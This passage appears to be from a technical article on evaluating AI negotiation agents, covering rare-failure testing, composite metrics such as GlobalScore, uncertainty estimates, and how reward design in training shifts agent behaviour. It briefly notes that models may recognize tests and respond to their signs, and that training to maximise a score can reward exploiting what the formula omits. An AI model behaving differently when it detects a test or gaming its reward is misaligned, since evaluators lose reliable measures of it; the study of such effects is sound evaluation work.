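Searching for rare failures can make tests less realistic, because the most extreme situations are often the least realistic. Eshra and colleagues, for example, use strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary as prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in deployment.

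Evaluators can make a model less likely to recognize a test by replaying real negotiations with the names and dates changed. They can also compare its behavior in the same situation with more and fewer signs of a test. A difference shows that the model is responding to those signs, but even if there is no difference, it may still have noticed the signs that remain.

The most realistic data come from deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts as a deployed model answers real queries. A firm could start with small contracts, require a person to approve any step that could start a conflict, and record how often the agent proposes such a step. The 3/n rule still applies, so a firm with 1,000 negotiations a year would need 30 years without a breakdown to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The count would restart with each new version of the model.

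## Combining the measures in one report

The measures answer different questions, so an agent can rank first on one and last on another. Suppose four agents each negotiate with the same partner over 10 points, and an ordinary impasse pays both sides zero:

- P agrees 90% of the time and splits the points 5–5.
- Q agrees 60% of the time and takes 8.
- R always agrees and takes 3.
- S agrees 99% of the time and takes 6, but the other 1% of its negotiations turn into a conflict that costs each side 100.

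| Agent | Own return | Joint value | Impasse rate | Product of mean payoffs | Agent's worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 9 | 10% | 20.25 | 0 |
| Q | 4.8 | 6 | 40% | 5.76 | 0 |
| R | 3.0 | 10 | 0% | 21 | 3 |
| S | 4.94 | 7.9 | 1% | 14.6 | −100 |

The rankings are:

| Measure | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | S | Q | P | R |
| Joint value | R | P | S | Q |
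| Impasse rate | R | S | P | Q |
| Product of mean payoffs | R | P | S | Q |
| Worst outcome | R | P and Q tie | | S |

R comes first on every measure except its own return, which its owner probably cares about most. S has the highest return, but only under the assumption that a conflict costs each side 100. If it cost each side more than 114, S would fall behind Q.

Small differences in how the evaluator calculates a measure can also change the ranking. The table multiplies the two sides' average payoffs. If the evaluator instead multiplied the payoffs in each negotiation and averaged the products, S would rank first with 123.8, because when both sides lose 100, the product is positive 10,000.

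### A minimum report

No single column is enough, but a report doesn't need every measure either. These four entries cover most of what can go wrong:

| Entry | What it would reveal here |
|---|---|
| Impasse rate in feasible negotiations, and false-agreement rate in infeasible ones | Q's missed deals |
| Average gain of each side, counting impasses, next to the average available | R's small share and the value Q destroys |
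| How often either side ended up worse off than with no deal, and the worst loss | S's conflicts |
| The agent's loss and the attacker's gain with the strongest attacker found | Whether R would also accept 1 point |

Joint value, destroyed value and own share can all be calculated from the second entry. If the parties' payoffs can't be added, the evaluator can replace destroyed value with the most each side could have gained without lowering the other's payoff.

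The first three entries need a separate line for each kind of partner: copies of the agent, agents from other developers, and any partner the firm already expects to meet. An average over partners can hide a failure to generalize. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two OpenAI models and tested them with two unfamiliar buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved its average score by 0.050 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But it scored 0.175 higher with Terra than with Sonnet 5, while other versions of the same seller had gaps of only 0.032 to 0.079. These figures imply that it gained almost nothing with Sonnet 5. With only one buyer from each company, the test can't show whether the seller had adapted to OpenAI's models in general or only suited Terra.

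The report also has to state the choices behind the numbers. These include the six things to fix before the first negotiation, from the disagreement payoffs to the partners, and several that come up later:

- how the evaluator put the two sides' payoffs on one scale
- the assumed cost of a conflict
- the fairness rule, if the report calls any division unfair
- which episodes or models the evaluator excluded, and how invalid moves count

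The report should also list any choices that changed after the results came in. Tabacof and Joglekar named four main comparisons in advance, corrected them for multiple testing and labeled the rest exploratory. They also kept a log of departures from their plan. According to one entry, they had planned to double the number of negotiations over used cars, a product category absent from training, but didn't run the extra ones because of the cost.

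### How certain each number is

The entries need very different amounts of data. With 100 negotiations per agent, the difference between P's and Q's impasse rates is more than five standard errors. Their returns differ by only 0.3, and that difference would reach two standard errors at about 750 negotiations per agent. Separating Q's returns from S's would take about 25,000, because they are closer still and S's rare conflicts make its average noisy. A report that gives one sample size and no intervals would make all three comparisons look equally reliable.

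Giving every agent the same scenarios reduces noise because the evaluator can compare results within each scenario. Tabacof and Joglekar used 64 random seeds to generate scenarios in nine product categories, and each seller negotiated every scenario with both buyers, for a total of 1,152 negotiations per seller. Negotiations that share a seed may not be independent, so treating all 1,152 as independent could make the intervals too narrow. Tabacof and Joglekar therefore resampled the scenario seeds, much as Li and Wellman resampled training seeds, and kept the 18 negotiations from each seed together. Their interval for the average difference between two sellers is the middle 95% of 10,000 resampled averages.

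For a seller with 12 billion parameters, training raised the score by 0.063, with an interval from 0.052 to 0.075.

That interval covers only chance variation in the scenarios. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller once, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary between training runs. A firm buying one finished agent can ignore this, but showing that a training method works requires several runs.

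Resampling also can't account for conflicts that never occurred in the test. If a test included none of S's conflicts, every resample would show a return of 6 and a joint value of 10. For rare conflicts, the report should instead give the number observed, the number of trials and the resulting upper bound on the conflict rate.

### What can be left out

If payoffs are money and the parties can pay each other, the report can omit the product of payoffs and the distance to the Pareto frontier, because total dollars measure efficiency and each side's dollars show the division. When the parties bargain only over a price, destroyed value comes entirely from failed negotiations and false agreements, so the evaluator need only record the dollars lost to each.

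If disagreement is harmless because both sides keep what they had, there are no conflicts to search for. S would score much better with its conflicts replaced by ordinary impasses, ranking first on own return (5.94) and the product (23.5), and second on joint value (9.9). The evaluator still has to count loss-making deals, because an agent can sign a ruinous contract even when it could walk away without loss. If software blocks every contract outside the agent's limits, the evaluator can drop that count too, after checking that the block works.

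If only one agent is tested against a fixed partner, the report can leave out mirror-play and the fairness benchmark. It should still include the partner's average gain, which takes no extra work to record and shows whether the value the agent missed went to the partner or to nobody. The report can omit the attacker test only if partners cannot learn from the agent's behavior.

### What GlobalScore combines

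Many benchmarks go further and combine everything into one number. Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, built a benchmark of buyers and sellers that they later revised and retitled *From Chats to Markets*. Its main measure is GlobalScore. If the buyer and seller receive shares b and s of the available surplus in a deal reached in round t, then

GlobalScore = 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × (D + W × 4bs + E)

D is a bonus for reaching a deal, W is the weight on its quality, and E is a bonus for efficiency. The term 4bs is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything. With the limit of 20 rounds, a failed negotiation scores −15 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹), or about −2.6.

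Under this formula, every valid deal earns the whole efficiency bonus, however long it took, so E works just like D. Speed matters only through the discount of 1% per round. The penalty for failure is nominally 15 but effectively 2.6. A price outside either side's limit also scores −2.6, so a loss-making deal scores the same as a timeout.

The original version set D, W and E to 30, 55 and 15. The revised version uses 10, 80 and 10. If all deals close in the first round, the four agents score:

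| Agent | Original weights | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|
| P | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Q | 47.1 | 41.7 |
| R | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| S | 96.8 | 95.8 |

S wins under both sets of weights because it loses only 2.6 points per conflict, and it would still win if each side lost a million in a conflict. P and R trade places because the revised weights give more credit for an even split. Neither set of weights is wrong, but someone who saw only one column wouldn't know that the order of P and R depends on the weights.

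GlobalScore also doesn't show who gained. An agent that always agreed and took 7 would score the same as R, which takes 3. *AgenticPay* therefore reports separate scores for buyers and sellers, which differ a lot. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had almost the same GlobalScore (82.2 and 81.7), but sellers scored 73.3 and buyers 61.1 with Gemini, while sellers scored 81.1 and buyers 58.5 with GPT-5.2.

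A low score can come from bad deals or from missed ones. Qwen3-14B scored 63.9, about 18 points below GPT-5.2, and timed out in 20.7% of tasks. Removing those failures gives an average of about 81 for the deals it reached, almost the same as GPT-5.2's, though the tasks it finished may have been easier. In 43.5% of its failures, the buyer's and seller's prices had come within five units of each other. A developer who saw only the 63.9 might try to improve the quality of Qwen's deals, when the bigger problem was failing to close them.

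Differences in the composite score can also be too small to interpret. Over three seeds of the revised benchmark, GPT-5.4 averaged 35.4 (standard deviation 1.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 34.9 (standard deviation 1.0), so their order could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 42.1, a lead much larger than the variation between runs.

A composite score is still convenient for a leaderboard, and it does little harm if its parts appear next to it. It becomes riskier when developers train an agent to maximize it, because training can reward the agent for exploiting whatever the formula leaves out.

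### When a measure becomes the training target

Bergemann and colleagues tested what happens when bargaining scores become a reward. They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to negotiate a price as either buyer or seller. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the partner and this reward:

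reward = 0.5 × readable messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + own share of the surplus

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two are the fraction of messages that contain a readable command and the fraction of those commands that run. Consistency means the agent doesn't accept a deal worse than one it has rejected, or propose terms worse than ones its partner has rejected. The last term is zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a deal that loses it money. A seller that sells below its minimum price can therefore earn the same reward as one that rightly walks away, up to 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points.

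Unlike the reward, the evaluation kept three scores apart. Individual rationality was how often an agent accepted a loss, own surplus was its share of the gains in valid deals, and joint gains were the deal rate in feasible negotiations. These are the results for sellers with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, from 400 feasible and 400 infeasible negotiations per row. The last column multiplies the deal rate by the own share to estimate the seller's return as a percentage of the available surplus:

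| Seller | Accepted a loss, infeasible cases | Own share of deals | Deal rate, feasible cases | Own return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 4.0% | 32.5% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| 8B, after imitation | 0.5% | 60.6% | 70.3% | 42.5% |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 31.7% | 78.3% | 24.8% |
| 14B, untrained | 0.0% | 39.4% | 97.3% | 38.3% |
| 14B, after imitation | 0.3% | 58.0% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
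| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 40.2% | 99.0% | 39.8% |

Imitation made both sellers tougher. This helped the smaller one, whose return rose by more than half. The larger seller's share of each deal also rose, but it missed so many deals that its return fell by a quarter. The buyer's return also fell, from about 59% to 21% of the surplus. An evaluator who looked only at the seller's share of completed deals would have concluded that the larger seller had improved.

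Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these changes. The deal rates recovered, the shares fell back, and the smaller seller again accepted losses. With o3-mini, a buyer it hadn't trained with, the smaller seller accepted a loss in 6.5% of infeasible negotiations, compared with 4.0% before any training. On most measures, both models ended within two percentage points of where they started.

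Bergemann and colleagues attribute these results to the reward. They argue that reinforcement learning pushed the agents to close deals because closing a deal can earn something and walking away never does. This explains why nothing discouraged loss-making deals, but it doesn't fully explain the other results, because the last term of the reward already accounts for missed deals. Averaged over feasible negotiations, that term is roughly the own return in the table. For the smaller seller it fell from 42.5% to 24.8%, so reinforcement learning made the agent worse at the part of its reward that measured bargaining. The same happened in six of the eight combinations of model, role and partner, and only the larger seller improved. Gains in the other three terms may have outweighed the loss, for example if a quick deal leaves fewer chances to send a faulty message or contradict an earlier offer.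 The training may also have failed to find the better strategy.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for loss-making deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer with a similar penalty for offers above its budget. Such offers fell from 10.35% of negotiations to 0.10%, while the buyer's deal rate rose from 73% to 92% and its share of the surplus in those deals rose from 24% to 84%. The two studies used different models, partners and training procedures, so the penalty may not be the only reason Liu, Chen and colleagues got a better result.

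Even this reward counted only the buyer's own gain. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer (0.408 against 0.182). But it reached a deal in only 75.0% of negotiations, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4, so its impasse rate was almost three times as high.

The reward may not reveal whether training creates value or only moves it. Tabacof and Joglekar rewarded their sellers for their own payoff, with a penalty for failing to agree. They trained their 12-billion-parameter seller at two learning rates. In scenarios where both the trained and untrained sellers reached a deal, the results were:

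| Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| Three times higher | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |

Each side's payoff runs from 0 to 1. At the standard rate, 88% of the seller's gain came from the buyer, and the change in joint payoff was too small to distinguish from zero. At the higher rate, the seller gained only slightly more, but almost half of its gain was new value. Both runs used the same reward, and the difference between their effects is clear only from the buyer's payoff.
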